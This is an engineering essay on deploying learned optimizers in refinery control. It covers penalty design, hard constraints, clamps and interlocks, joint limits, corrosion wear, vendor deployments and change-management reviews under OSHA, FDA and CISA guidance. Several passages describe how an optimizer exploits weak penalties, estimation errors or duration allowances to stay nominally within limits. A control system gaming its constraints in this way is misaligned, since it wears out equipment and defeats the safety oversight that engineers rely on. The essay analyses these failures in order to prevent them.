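| Column pressure | At most 1.6 bar gauge (standard) and 2.2 (safe operating limit) | Above 1.6, bring it down within a day; at 2.2, cut heater firing at once | Online sensor |
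| Column top temperature | At least 220 °F, to keep water from condensing | Reduce reflux | Online sensor |
| Column loading | At most 85% of flooding | Cut feed | Calculation from flows, temperatures and pressure |
| pH of the condensed water | At least 5.5 | Inject more neutralizer; tell the corrosion engineer | Laboratory sample every 12 hours |
| Heater tube metal temperature | Above 950 °F for no more than 24 hours at a time | Reduce firing and find the cause | Online sensor and a clock |
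| Cooling water supply temperature | At most 85 °F | Cut feed | Online sensor, but another department runs the cooling system |

Pressure and top temperature are the easiest limits to convert because the optimizer can test both before every move. However, the converted constraints leave out the action required when a limit is exceeded. If a failed condenser pushes the pressure to 2.2 bar, the register requires an immediate cut in firing, whereas an optimizer might lower the pressure gradually to protect production. The site has to program that action separately in the control system, which should also switch the optimizer off. Both limits apply only to normal operation, so the optimizer also needs to be off during start-up and shutdown. A pressure sensor stuck at 1.2 bar would also satisfy the constraint indefinitely, whatever the actual pressure.

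Column loading is an inferred variable, meaning that software calculates it from other readings. Every such calculation has some error, and an optimizer tends to find operating points where the error makes conditions look better than they are. If the calculation underestimates loading at high reflux, those conditions will look both safe and profitable, and the optimizer will hold the column there. A constraint based on predicted corrosion would have the same problem. A set of industrial cases hosted by Japan's fire and disaster agency, FDMA, includes software that predicts pipe corrosion from process data. The predictions are meant to help engineers choose operating limits. An optimizer could use them too, but only with an allowance for their errors.

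If pH results arrive every 12 hours, an optimizer that makes one move a minute makes 720 moves between results. A morning move that turns the water acidic might not show up until the evening. It is better to constrain the variables that control the pH, for example by requiring a minimum flow of neutralizer for each barrel of feed and capping how far the feed rate may change between samples. But these constraints don't limit the acid itself, so a feed with more chloride could make the water corrosive even at the required neutralizer flow.

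The tube temperature limit depends on duration, so the optimizer needs a memory. A policy that receives only the current readings cannot distinguish the first hour above 950 °F from the twenty-third. Engineers can add a timer to its inputs, but the optimizer could then hold the tubes above 950 °F for 23 hours, drop below for one hour, and repeat. The tubes would be too hot about 96% of the time without ever exceeding the 24-hour allowance. An operator would understand that the 24 hours are for finding out what went wrong, so it is safer to forbid the optimizer from choosing any state above 950 °F and to keep the allowance for upsets. The site can also cap the tube life used in a year, counting an hour at 1000 °F as seven hours, as in the earlier creep calculation.

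The optimizer cannot change the cooling water temperature. If engineers enter the 85 °F limit as an ordinary constraint, the optimization problem has no solution on a hot day when the water reaches 87 °F. The limit is more useful as a trigger. Above 85 °F, the control system could impose a lower feed limit or return control of the column to the operators.

### Penalties and averages

Many learned optimizers use reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical score after each one, and gradually comes to favour the actions that score well. The simplest way to include a limit is to subtract a penalty from the score:

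**score = profit − penalty rate × amount over the limit**

Suppose every 0.1 bar above the 1.6 bar limit earns an extra $200 an hour, and the designer sets the penalty at $150 an hour. The software gains $50 an hour by breaking the limit, so it will learn to break it. A penalty of $1,000 removes that incentive, but the software may still choose settings that occasionally breach the limit. If running closer to the limit earns an extra $50 an hour and causes a 0.1 bar breach in one hour out of fifty, the average penalty is only $20 an hour, so the riskier setting still scores higher.

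Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, note that good penalty values can be hard to find and that penalties do not guarantee strict compliance. They distinguish statistical safety, where the software satisfies a constraint on average, from hard safety, where it does so at every time step. Either can apply during training, while the software is still exploring, or after deployment, once the policy has settled.

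Capping the expected total of violations is more formal than penalizing them, but it too gives only statistical safety. If a site allows an average of one minute a day above 2.2 bar, a policy could meet that target over a year with 364 days below the limit and one excursion of about six hours, easily long enough for the column to reach its trip.

According to Bloor and colleagues, process plants typically need hard safety during both training and deployment, whereas standard methods mostly provide statistical safety for a finished policy. Training in a simulator removes most of the danger from training, because simulated failures hurt no one. Safety in the plant then depends on how closely the simulator matches it. If the software continues to learn after installation, its exploration puts real equipment at risk.

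Designers can also limit the probability of a violation. This is stricter than limiting an average, but high percentages can be misleading. A policy that stays inside a limit with 99.9% probability each minute still spends nearly nine hours a year outside it. If a policy meets each of six limits 99% of the time, and the violations are independent, it meets all six at once only 94% of the time. A reviewer who sees "99% safe" should ask whether the figure covers one limit or all of them, and over what period.

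### Hard constraints and margins

A hard constraint removes the forbidden option. Model predictive control, the usual method in advanced process control, works this way. At each step, it predicts the plant's response over the next minutes or hours and solves for the best moves that keep the predictions within the limits. Bloor and colleagues consider this explicit handling of constraints a major advantage over reinforcement learning. They describe two ways to combine the methods. In one, a learned policy chooses economic targets and a model predictive controller moves the plant towards them within the limits. In the other, the software chooses each action by solving a constrained problem that uses its learned action values.

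Even a hard constraint applies only to the model's predictions. If the model underestimates a pressure rise, the real pressure can pass the limit while the predicted pressure stays below it. After a condenser failure, there may be no move that satisfies every limit, so engineers need to decide in advance which limit the software should relax first. The critical, standard and informational levels are a starting point, but they don't settle every conflict between limits at the same level.

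To allow for such errors, engineers can give the optimizer a tighter limit than the one in the register. The survey calls the difference a back-off:

**optimizer's limit = register limit − allowance for model error − allowance for control error**

The register limit for column loading is 85% of flooding. If the calculated loading has a standard error of 2 percentage points, subtracting two standard errors (4 points) and another point for controller swings gives the optimizer a limit of 80%. If the errors are normally distributed, the calculation will be too low by more than 4 points only about 2% of the time. The margin reduces the column's usable capacity by roughly 6%.

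The standard error usually comes from the plant's past operating data, so the calculation may be much less accurate in a new state the optimizer finds. Bloor and colleagues describe a method that estimates the model's uncertainty at each state and widens the margin where the model has little data. This is better than a fixed margin if the uncertainty estimate is sound.

### Clamps and trips outside the optimizer

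The constraints so far are part of the optimizer's own software, so a programming error or a bad training run could defeat them. A set-point clamp sits in the distributed control system instead, so retraining the optimizer does not affect the clamp. The control system accepts a set point from the optimizer only if it lies within a fixed range, and can also limit how far the set point moves at one time. A technician can test a clamp in minutes by sending a value outside the range and confirming that the control system refuses it.

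A clamp limits what the optimizer can request, but the plant may not follow the request. Even if a clamp holds the pressure set point at or below 1.5 bar, the pressure can still reach 2.2 bar when the condenser fails. If the optimizer moves valves directly, the clamp has to limit the valve opening, which is even less directly connected to pressure or temperature.

One case in the FDMA's set adds a check for unfamiliar plant states, which clamps cannot detect because each variable can be within its clamp while the combination is new. ENEOS Corporation, a Japanese oil company, and the AI company Preferred Networks describe software that sends its chosen values straight to a plant. The design keeps those values within the allowable range for safe operation. It also requires the software to report "this is an unknown field" when the plant's state is outside the training data, and sets a maximum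 rate for wrongly treating an unfamiliar state as familiar. The case gives the design requirements but no results from testing them.

In the same design, separate rule-based logic can overwrite the software's output. Interlocks, which automatically block an action or stop equipment when a set condition occurs, can act regardless of what the software does. An overview of Japan's guidelines for AI in plant safety, also hosted by FDMA, likewise lists an external mechanism that corrects the AI's output, an independent safety system, and human involvement.

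The optimizer may read the status of the safety instrumented system but should have no control over it, including no permission to change a trip setting, activate a bypass or reset a shutdown. It should also be able to read alarm settings but not change them, since raising one would give operators less warning.

An optimizer can still reduce the protection a trip gives by making it act more often. Suppose the column reaches its pressure trip once in ten years and the trip fails on one demand in a hundred. An unprotected pressure rise occurs about once in a thousand years. If the optimizer runs the column closer to the trip and demands rise to one a year, the interval falls to a hundred years, even though the trip itself is unchanged. The layer of protection analysis will still contain the old demand rate unless someone updates it, so a site should count trip demands before and after it installs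 an optimizer.

### Tuning a recipe instead of moving the valves

Another option is to give the software fewer decisions. Brandner and Lucia (2025), in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, tested this in a simulation of an industrial reactor that makes polymer in batches. Many batch plants follow a recipe written by experts, such as "raise the feed at this rate until the tank holds this much", and simple controllers carry out each step. The test kept the steps fixed and let the software choose only 14 numbers in them, including feed ramps, temperature set points, controller settings and the points for switching between phases.

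For comparison, Brandner and Lucia trained 288 versions of a direct optimizer, which set the feed and the cooling temperatures itself, and ran each version on 50 batches with different starting conditions. Only 58 versions finished every batch within the five hours allowed, and only two of those violated constraints in fewer than 5% of the recorded states. The best one violated them in 1.54% of states. The selected recipe-tuning versions had no violations, and on average they finished more than an hour sooner than a fixed recipe with reasonable values.

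Both designs used penalties for violations, so the improvement came mainly from the structure of the recipe. Even a poorly trained version followed steps an expert had written. An operator can also read the 14 numbers before the batch starts, which is much harder with a stream of individual moves.

Fifty batches is a small test, because a policy with no violations in 50 batches could still have a true violation rate as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. The results also come from a simulator, not a working reactor. The safety argument assumes that experts can certify a range for the parameters. If each of the 14 parameters has a minimum and a maximum, there are 16,384 combinations of extremes alone, and no expert will have tried more than a few.

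### When two safe values are unsafe together

Just two variables can form a harmful combination. The register allows a column pressure of up to 1.6 bar gauge and a top temperature as low as 220 °F. The temperature limit is meant to keep corrosive water from condensing, but the dew point (the temperature at which water condenses) rises with pressure, as in the earlier example of the standard limit.

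Suppose half the molecules in the vapour at the top of the column are steam. At the column's usual pressure of 1.1 bar, the dew point is about 214 °F, so a top temperature of 220 °F keeps the steel dry. At 1.6 bar, the dew point is about 225 °F. A column running at 1.6 bar and 220 °F therefore meets both limits, but acidic water condenses on the steel.

The engineer who chose 220 °F probably assumed the usual pressure, and the limit may have worked for years because crews rarely ran the column at both limits at once. An optimizer may do so. If a higher pressure lets the condenser handle more feed, and a lower top temperature gives a more valuable product, profit is highest when both variables are at their limits.

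The register needs a joint limit, in which the permitted value of one variable depends on the other. Between 1.1 and 1.6 bar, the dew point rises by about 22 °F per bar. With a margin of 10 °F, the limit becomes:

**minimum top temperature = 224 + 22 × (pressure − 1.1)**

At 1.1 bar the minimum is 224 °F, and at 1.6 bar it is 235 °F. An optimizer can apply this pressure-dependent limit as easily as a fixed one, but the formula is correct only while half the vapour is steam. If the steam flow varies much, the site should calculate the dew point continuously, which makes it another inferred variable with its own error.

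It is hard to know which pairs to examine. Six variables form 15 pairs, which a team can discuss in an afternoon, but fifty variables form 1,225. Engineers can shorten the list by starting from the damage mechanisms, because each mechanism usually depends on only a few variables. They can also run the trained optimizer in the simulator, list the states where the simulated process spends most of its time, and ask a corrosion engineer to look at those first. This second method works only while the optimizer, the prices and the feed stay roughly the same.

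### The cost of staying just inside a limit

An optimizer can also wear out a pipe without entering a forbidden state at all. Designers often add extra thickness to a pipe wall for corrosion to consume, which they call a corrosion allowance. Suppose the allowance is 125 mils (a mil is a thousandth of an inch). The pipe loses 5 mils a year in normal operation and 20 mils a year when conditions are just inside the limit. If *f* is the fraction of time spent near the limit:

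**average loss per year = 5 × (1 − f) + 20 × f**

Dividing 125 by this loss gives the number of years that the allowance will last.

| Time just inside the limit | Average loss, mils a year | Life of the allowance, years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 25 |
| 5% | 5.75 | 22 |
| 50% | 12.5 | 10 |
| 90% | 18.5 | 6.8 |

A crew that approaches the limit only during occasional disturbances might be in the second row. An optimizer that runs near the limit because it is profitable could be in the last row. The excursion log would be empty in both cases. If inspectors had assumed normal operation and planned to measure the pipe after ten years, they would find that it had lost 185 mils, 60 more than the allowance.

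One solution is to limit the time spent near the limit as well as the variable itself. For the allowance to last 20 years, the average loss must not exceed 6.25 mils a year, so the pipe can operate near the limit for at most 8.3% of the time, or about 30 days a year. Engineers can define a band just below the limit and cap the hours the optimizer spends there over any 12 months.

Another option is to charge the optimizer for the wear. If replacing the pipe costs $500,000, each mil of the allowance is worth $4,000, and running near the limit all year consumes an extra $60,000 of steel. If it also brings in an extra $2 million, replacing the pipe early may be sensible, but the site has to decide that deliberately and move the inspections and the replacement forward. The thickness limit must remain fixed because the charge covers only the steel, not the harm a leak could do.

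### Results from live plants

Companies have put such software on working plants, but most of the published evidence comes from the vendors and their customers. The longest record is from a butadiene plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, formerly owned by JSR and now by ENEOS Materials. Yokogawa (2022), a control system vendor, announced that its reinforcement learning software had run a distillation column there for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022.

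The software controlled two valves to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 article sponsored by Yokogawa, operators had been adjusting these valves about every 15 minutes because conventional control could not manage them. The companies trained the software in a simulator. Operators then spent six months reviewing its recommendations and manually entering the ones they accepted. The software began controlling the valves directly only after this review, within rule-based limits and with the existing alarms and interlocks still active. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said that the AI "was never the only safety barrier".

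Engineers also checked the software against past operating data. This can expose obviously bad recommendations, but it cannot show the result of a move that nobody made. Bloor and colleagues describe the same problem in formal methods for judging a policy from historical records. If the old controller always responded the same way, the records contain no evidence about any other response. The six months of supervised use were therefore probably the more informative test.

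Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted the software after almost a year of use, and claimed a 40% cut in steam compared with manual control. That cut is relative to the steam previously used to maintain the column's liquid level, not the whole plant's steam use. Sakura said that the software had run for more than four years without model-related problems.

The accounts disagree about whether the same model stayed in use after the maintenance shutdown. The 2023 announcement presents the model's ability to stay in use after maintenance work changed the plant as a strength. But Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that a new, more stable version started up after that shutdown, in April 2022. If so, the four years of operation were not a test of a single unchanged policy, and each new version would need its own approval.

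On the same page, plant staff say that the software sometimes moved the valves in ways humans would never think of. During the 35 days, operators phoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop it. The staff say that they are now comfortable with the software, that they can return to normal control at any time, and that it keeps the level within 5% of its target. None of these accounts covers how close other variables came to their limits. Since the task was to steady a level and save heat, the project provides little evidence about software that makes money by running a process close to a limit.

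A larger application is at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several of its software agents were controlling the unit that removes acid gases (hydrogen sulfide and carbon dioxide) from natural gas. In such units, a solution of amines absorbs the acid gases, and steam then drives them out so that the solution can be reused. Yokogawa trained the agents in a simulator and introduced them in three phases. Engineer Live's *AI agency*, a trade article, adds that engineers used the simulator to check how the agents behaved at operating boundaries, and that the plant's interlocks remained intact.

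Yokogawa claims that the agents have reduced amine and steam use by 10% to 15% and power use by about 5%, though it described these as initial results from an evaluation still under way. The announcement does not specify whether the amine figure refers to the solution circulating in the unit or to the fresh amine bought to replace losses. If less solution circulates while the unit removes the same amount of acid gas, each litre carries about 11% to 18% more gas. Amine solution generally corrodes carbon steel faster when it carries more acid gas, so the amount it carries would need its own integrity window. If the plant is instead buying less fresh amine, this concern does not arise. Engineer Live expects less amine degradation and lower maintenance needs, but gives no corrosion measurements.

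In 2026, the trade magazine Chemical Processing reported that Evonik Oxeno, a German chemical business, was using AI-based models at sites in Marl and Antwerp. The models combine machine learning with equations for the process and draw on more than a million simulations that Evonik ran beforehand. They recommend operating conditions within seconds, and operators review the recommendations before changing anything.

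Evonik's researchers reported that average daily steam use in one distillation process fell by 6% after operators began using the models in late 2024. Other changes at the plant may explain part of this before-and-after difference. The company is now developing a way to send the results to the control system automatically. Until then, an operator can reject a recommendation for a reason that is not in any register, such as a noisy pump. Before removing that step, Evonik's engineers will need to find out which recommendations operators have rejected and why, and turn those reasons into constraints.

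### The comparison with advanced process control

Advanced process control has pushed plants against their limits for decades, so a control engineer could object that none of this is new. According to Yokogawa's 2022 announcement, such control reduces variation, which lets a plant run closer to its limits. The objection is largely right about wear. Under the same conditions, a pipe corrodes at 20 mils a year whichever software is in control, and conventional software will also run a column at 1.6 bar and 220 °F if the register allows it. A site that has never done these calculations for its existing controllers should do them now, whether or not it plans to buy a learned optimizer.

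Model predictive controllers and policies trained with penalties differ mostly in how engineers can inspect and change the constraints. In a model predictive controller, the pressure limit is a number in a table. If the corrosion engineer wants 1.5 bar instead of 1.6, someone changes the number and the controller uses it at the next step. In a policy trained with penalties, the effect of the limit is spread across thousands of fitted values, and changing the limit may mean retraining the policy and approving it again. Designers can avoid retraining by making the limit one of the policy's inputs, but they then have to test the policy over the whole range of limits it might receive.

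A learned optimizer is also harder to test than a conventional controller. Most conventional controllers use linear models, so an engineer who knows the response to a small change can estimate the response to a larger one. A neural network may respond smoothly across most of its range but abruptly in a small part of it. Bloor and colleagues point out that standard reinforcement learning does not in itself guarantee stability, which control theory can often establish for conventional designs. The plant tests behind most conventional models also cover the usual operating region, whereas a policy trained in a simulator may steer the plant towards a region where nobody has tested it.

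Yokogawa describes conventional control as poor at handling rapid vaporization and major changes in composition. This is a vendor's argument for a new product, but it is consistent with the trouble operators had at Yokkaichi. Brandner and Lucia note that model predictive control can perform much worse when its model is wrong, and that very detailed models may take too long to solve. A learned policy that handles such conditions well could keep a plant further from its limits than a conventional controller that operators repeatedly have to switch off.

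In the layered design, a learned policy sets targets and a model predictive controller enforces the limits, which are kept in a table that engineers can read. The design does not correct errors in that table. If the entries are still 1.6 bar and 220 °F, with no limit on the combination of pressure and temperature, the controller will let acidic water condense at the top of the column.

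## Reviewing the optimizer as a change to the plant

A missing limit, such as the one on pressure and temperature together, may do no harm for years until an optimizer starts running the plant in the range that limit should have ruled out. The change review is the site's best chance to find the gap before that happens. According to *Closed-Loop Model to Optimize Management of Change System* (2023), an AIChE conference talk, management of change fails mainly because nobody starts a review for a change that needs one. Software changes could easily be missed this way, since retraining a model adds no visible pipe or valve. A site can reduce this risk by listing in advance which events require a review.

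### Events in the optimizer's life

The answers below follow from the wording of OSHA's rule and its Appendix C, *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)*. Neither mentions learned software, and OSHA does not appear to have published an interpretation that does, so an inspector might answer differently.

| Event | Does management of change apply? | What the review should ask |
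|---|---|---|
| First installation | Yes | Which limits did engineers leave out of the optimizer, and where does it run the plant in simulation? |
| Promotion from advice to direct control | Yes, even if the software stays the same | Which recommendations did operators reject, and what will stop those moves now? |
| Retraining | Yes, though a short form may be enough | In which conditions do the old and new versions choose different set points? |
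| New objective or price | Yes for an objective; for a price, only outside a range already reviewed | Which limits will the plant now run against? |
| New feed | Yes, with or without an optimizer | Do the training data include a similar feed, and do the integrity windows still hold? |
| Replaced sensor | Not if it meets the specification, but the site should still check it | Does it read the same as the old one? |
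| Widened limit | Yes | How many hours a year will the plant spend in the added range? |
| Removal | Yes, unless it is a brief switch-off | What will choose the set points, and has anyone maintained it? |

Installing the optimizer may need a pre-startup safety review as well as the change form. OSHA's rule requires the review if a modification is significant enough to change the process safety information. The review must confirm that procedures are adequate and that every operator has completed training. On a running unit, it makes sense to hold the review before the optimizer can write to the control system.

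OSHA also advises that operating instructions describe the logic of control software, because operators may not be able to work it out themselves. Nobody can write out a neural network's logic in a procedure, but the site can state what the optimizer maximizes, which set points it moves, how far and how often it moves them, which limits it stays within, and what makes it switch off.

The vendor may consider the training data and model design trade secrets. The rule requires employers to give the people who compile process safety information, analyse hazards and write procedures all the information they need, even if it is a trade secret. The employer may ask them to sign confidentiality agreements. The duty to provide this information falls on the employer, not the vendor, so the site should secure access in the purchase contract.

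Promoting the optimizer to direct control removes the operators' check on each recommendation. Imubit, which sells this kind of software, reports that successful deployments often begin in advisory mode, with operators deciding whether to act. If the software makes a recommendation every 15 minutes and operators reject 5% of them, they reject about five a day. After promotion, the plant would receive all five moves. The reviewers should go through the rejected moves and identify what will prevent the harmful ones once operators no longer screen them.

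The site may later decide it needs fewer operators because the optimizer makes the routine moves. OSHA's rule does not list staffing among the changes that need review, but *Management of Organizational Change* (Fairfax, 2009), a memorandum to OSHA's regional administrators, explains that a staffing cut can trigger a review if the remaining operators may be unable to follow the existing procedures. The employer then has to ensure that operations stay safe in emergency upsets as well as in normal production. It would therefore have to judge whether the smaller crew could cope if the optimizer failed during an upset.

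Retraining is likely to be one of the most frequent events, because catalysts age, exchangers foul and feeds shift. Imubit notes that a model trained on last year's data gradually loses accuracy as a result. A site could legitimately exempt a retrained model as a replacement in kind only if the design specification also described where the optimizer runs the plant. Every retrained version would meet a specification that only requires the software to read 40 inputs, move six set points and obey the limits register, even a version that runs the column in a completely different region. In any case, Appendix C counts computer program revisions as changes.

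A new price can change how the optimizer runs the plant as much as new software can. Suppose raising the heater outlet temperature by 10 °F turns another 20 barrels an hour into a lighter product and costs $100 an hour in fuel. The move loses $20 an hour if the lighter product is worth $4 a barrel more, but gains $20 an hour if it is worth $6 more. A $2 change in price could move the heater from the cool end of its permitted range to the hot end. Reviewing every price update would be impractical, so engineers can run the optimizer in the simulator at the extremes of the prices they expect and review the resulting operating conditions. The control system can then reject prices outside that range until someone has reviewed them.

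The exemption can miss a real change when a sensor is replaced. Suppose the old thermometer at the top of the column read 4 °F low, so the true temperature was 224 °F when the display showed 220 °F. The new one is accurate and meets the specification. An optimizer that still holds a reading of 220 °F will run the column 4 °F colder, which uses up 4 °F of the 10 °F margin that keeps acidic water from condensing. A technician can find the difference by comparing the two sensors before removing the old one. If the sensor also serves the safety instrumented system, a separate standard, ANSI/ISA-84, applies. The engineering textbook *Safety Instrumented Systems* quotes a clause of that standard that requires change procedures for anything except a like-for-like replacement.

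Widening a limit has more effect with an optimizer than with operators. Operators might use the added range on a few busy days, whereas an optimizer may move into it within hours and stay there if doing so is profitable. If the wider limit is temporary, the site has to restore the old value in the optimizer when the approval expires, which could require retraining if the policy learned the limit through penalties.

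Operators must be free to switch the optimizer off at any moment without filling in a form. Removing it permanently should require one, because the conventional controller it replaced may have been idle for years. The plant may have changed since the tests used to design that controller, and some current operators may never have used it.

### Is a new operating point inside the limits a change?

None of these events covers the most common case, in which the optimizer moves the plant to a new operating point while the software, prices, feed and limits stay the same. Under the inside-limits convention, such a move does not count as a change.

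Industry guidance supports the convention. *Property Risk Consulting Guidelines*, from the insurer AXA XL Risk Consulting, classifies a shift in product purity as a replacement in kind if it stays within operating limits and as a change if it goes outside them. An optimizer that acts once a minute makes 1,440 moves a day, and the convention spares the site from reviewing each one. Advanced process control has moved set points inside approved limits for decades, usually without a review of each new value.

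The opposite reading starts from the rule itself, which covers changes to technology and does not exempt changes made inside the limits. Appendix C defines change to include all modifications to processing conditions other than replacements in kind. Its item on yield closely fits an optimizer, which is often bought to improve yield. The appendix gives operators flexibility inside the limits "to maintain safe operation", and a move made only for profit fits that wording less well. *Examples of Changes that Should Be Considered for Inclusion*, a training sheet that OSHA funded but did not endorse, lists "process conditions or limits", so conditions can count even if no limit moves. It also recommends a category for anything that "feels" like a change.

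A site can use the distinction between everyday adjustments and lasting changes here too, treating single moves as ordinary operation and reviewing any lasting shift to an unfamiliar region. If a site applied the first reading to everything, an optimizer could move the plant permanently to a state in which no crew has run it, with no review required. Applying the second reading to everything would require a review every minute.

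The site then needs a measurable definition of "lasting" and "unfamiliar". It could divide the last two years of operation into cells, with column pressure in steps of 0.1 bar and top temperature in steps of 5 °F, and call a cell unfamiliar if the plant spent less than ten hours there. If the optimizer spends more than 5% of a month (36 hours) in unfamiliar cells, the site opens a change review. The method works only for a few variables at a time. Six variables with ten steps each make a million cells, but two years contain only 17,520 hours, so nearly every cell would be unfamiliar.

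### One approval for states nobody has listed

An ordinary change review evaluates a specific change. If engineers propose raising a pressure from 1.3 to 1.5 bar, the corrosion engineer can calculate the effect at 1.5 bar. A review of an optimizer has to cover every state the optimizer might choose, and there are too many to check individually. Ten set points with five distinguishable levels each have about 9.8 million combinations, so a thousand simulator runs, each at a different combination, would cover about 0.01% of them.

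Reviewers must still address the effect on safety and health before the change is made. They can answer "none, because the optimizer stays inside the limits" only if every harmful state lies outside at least one limit. The register for the Texas City tower had no high limit on level, so an optimizer could have overfilled the tower while staying within every limit it listed.

Reviewers can test the claim by writing down which limit excludes each serious scenario in the process hazard analysis. If they can't name a limit for a scenario, they have found a gap. The test can miss hazards if the hazard analysis team considered only the states in which crews used to run the plant. The approval should therefore state which operating region the engineers tested, which limits it relies on and when it expires. The optimizer then needs a new review before it works outside that region, even if it would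 break no limit there.

### Pre-approved change plans

A site that retrains its optimizer every few months will find it hard to hold a full review each time. It could instead approve one plan in advance that states which kinds of retraining are allowed and which tests each new version must pass. OSHA has no template for this, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024; current version dated August 2025) describes such plans for medical devices that contain AI. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application for each one.

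A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make. FDA wants only a limited number, each specific enough to test, and all must keep the device within its intended use. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data and retrain, test and release the model. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests control those risks.

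The protocol also identifies what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or a measured drift. The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria beforehand and keeps the test data separate from the training data. If a new version fails for a reason the manufacturer can't resolve, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release that version. FDA suggests limiting how much the software can change through automatic updates. A change to the plan itself will generally need a new application.

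Most of this would suit a plant, especially FDA's recommendation to compare each new version with both the original and the latest one. Suppose the original optimizer spends 4% of its hours close to a corrosion limit, and the site lets each new version spend up to 10% more time there than the last. After eight retrainings, that share could reach 8.6%, even though every version passed its test. A fixed maximum of 6%, set from the original, would prevent this.

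The site should also limit how often engineers can retry a failed test. If an unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and they try 20 such versions, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Each retry needs fresh test scenarios and an explanation of the previous failure.

Other features of the medical system would not carry over. FDA is an outside reviewer with legal powers, and a manufacturer that departs from its plan generally breaks the law. Under OSHA's rule, employers approve their own changes, so a plant's plan is only as strict as its managers make it. A site could partly make up for this by requiring a signature from someone who does not report to the unit's management.

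Test data are also harder to obtain. FDA generally expects them to come from several sites that did not supply the training data, but a refinery may have only one such column. If engineers train and test the optimizer in the same simulator, an error in the simulator will affect both. An optimizer's moves also affect the readings it receives next, unlike the output of software that analyzes X-rays. Some medical software is closer to process control, and one of FDA's example scenarios covers ventilator settings.

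Congress has written predetermined change plans into medical device law, but OSHA's rule requires employers to address its five matters before any change and does not mention approving a series of changes in advance. The best support for a pre-approved plan is in Appendix C, which allows that a checklist reviewed by an authorized person may be enough where the impact is "minor and well understood". The full review of the plan would address the five matters for the permitted kinds of retraining, and a checklist would confirm that each new version fits the plan. A version that fails any test would not qualify as minor.

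### Automatic updates at Aramco

Some refiners already update models with less work from engineers. Computer Weekly's *Saudi Aramco deploys AI refinery system with Emerson* describes planning models that combine engineering equations with plant data to help choose and blend feeds and forecast product quality and profit. Aramco and Emerson say the system automates model updates and report a best-case prediction accuracy of 98.5% in key units. Aramco first used the models for catalytic reformers, which make high-octane gasoline components, and is extending them to hydrocrackers.

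These models plan production and do not control the plant, so the article is not evidence that automatic updates are safe in a controller. If a site took its optimizer's prices or production targets from a planning model, an automatic update to that model could still change what the optimizer aims for without anyone opening a change file. Such a site should check values from the planning model against the reviewed price range, as it would values typed in by a person.

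### Guidance from CISA and its partners

The most direct official advice on AI in plant control comes from cybersecurity agencies. Nine agencies from seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on 3 December 2025. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance is voluntary, and BP was among the companies that contributed to it.

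For software that only gives advice, CISA suggests running the recommendations through the site's existing change management process. It urges caution with software that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them, and advises sites to limit such control without "a human in the loop". If that meant approving every move, an optimizer that acts once a minute would take up 12 hours of an operator's time a day at 30 seconds a move. For software that updates control logic, CISA describes a more workable approach, in which safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes of state trigger human involvement.

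The guidance also recommends that sites:

- test the software away from the live plant first, moving to more realistic equipment as it matures
- set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, and provide a way back to conventional automation or manual operation
- keep an inventory of AI components and of everything that relies on them
- log the software's inputs and outputs under an identity of its own, which would let an investigator separate its moves from an operator's
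- add the new ways in which the software can fail to existing safety and incident procedures
- require vendors to disclose signs that the software can act wrongly, and keep control over disabling its AI features.

CISA warns that operators may lose the manual skills they need when the software fails. It also encourages sites to update models continuously with new data and to validate them in simulation before deployment. But it does not specify which updates need new approval, so each site has to define that in its own change procedure.

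### A one-page review of a retraining

The invented review below is for the column's optimizer, under a plan the site has already approved. The main fallback is the basic controllers rather than the optimizer's old version, because that version's errors prompted the retraining.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Replace version 7 with version 8. Only the fitted values differ; the objective, inputs, limits and set-point clamps stay the same. |
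| Trigger | Version 7's average error in predicting column pressure stayed above the plan's threshold of 0.04 bar for 14 days. The process engineer attributes this to condenser fouling. |
| Evidence: upsets | In 600 simulated upsets that engineers kept out of training, version 8 crossed no limit. At 95% confidence, its true rate in such upsets could still be as high as 0.5%. |
| Evidence: time near the corrosion limit | Version 1: 4% of hours. Version 7: 5%. Version 8: 5.5%. Plan's maximum: 6%. |
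| Evidence: unfamiliar states | 11 hours a month in simulation. The plan requires a full review above 36. |
| Failed attempts | One. An earlier candidate spent 7% of its hours near the corrosion limit because its training data omitted summer operation. The engineers corrected the data and used new test scenarios. |
| Approvers | The process engineer, corrosion engineer and operations manager sign. A process safety engineer from outside the unit confirms that the change fits the plan. The vendor supplies evidence but does not sign. |
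| Operator training | Before version 8 takes control, each crew attends a briefing on where it runs the column differently and practises a condenser failure from its usual operating point in the simulator. |
| Introduction | Seven days of advice only, then two weeks of direct control on day shifts with an engineer present. |
| Fallback | One switch returns the column to the basic controllers, at set points listed in the procedure. The control system does this automatically if pressure passes 1.6 bar gauge or an input fails. |
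| Expiry | Six months, or sooner if the site changes the feed, an input sensor or a limit. |

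## Whether operators could recover the plant from a state inside the limits

The fallback in the retraining review returns the column to its basic controllers with one switch. The operators then have to manage the plant from whatever state the optimizer left it in. To help them, existing practice provides written steps for correcting deviations, training, a process hazard analysis that considers human factors, a predetermined response at each safe operating limit, and alarms that leave time to carry out that response.

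Most of this help applies at or near a limit. A safe operating limit marks the point where troubleshooting must stop, so a site that relies on its limits alone assumes that troubleshooting can succeed from any state inside them. None of the rules or standards described so far requires anyone to check that assumption.

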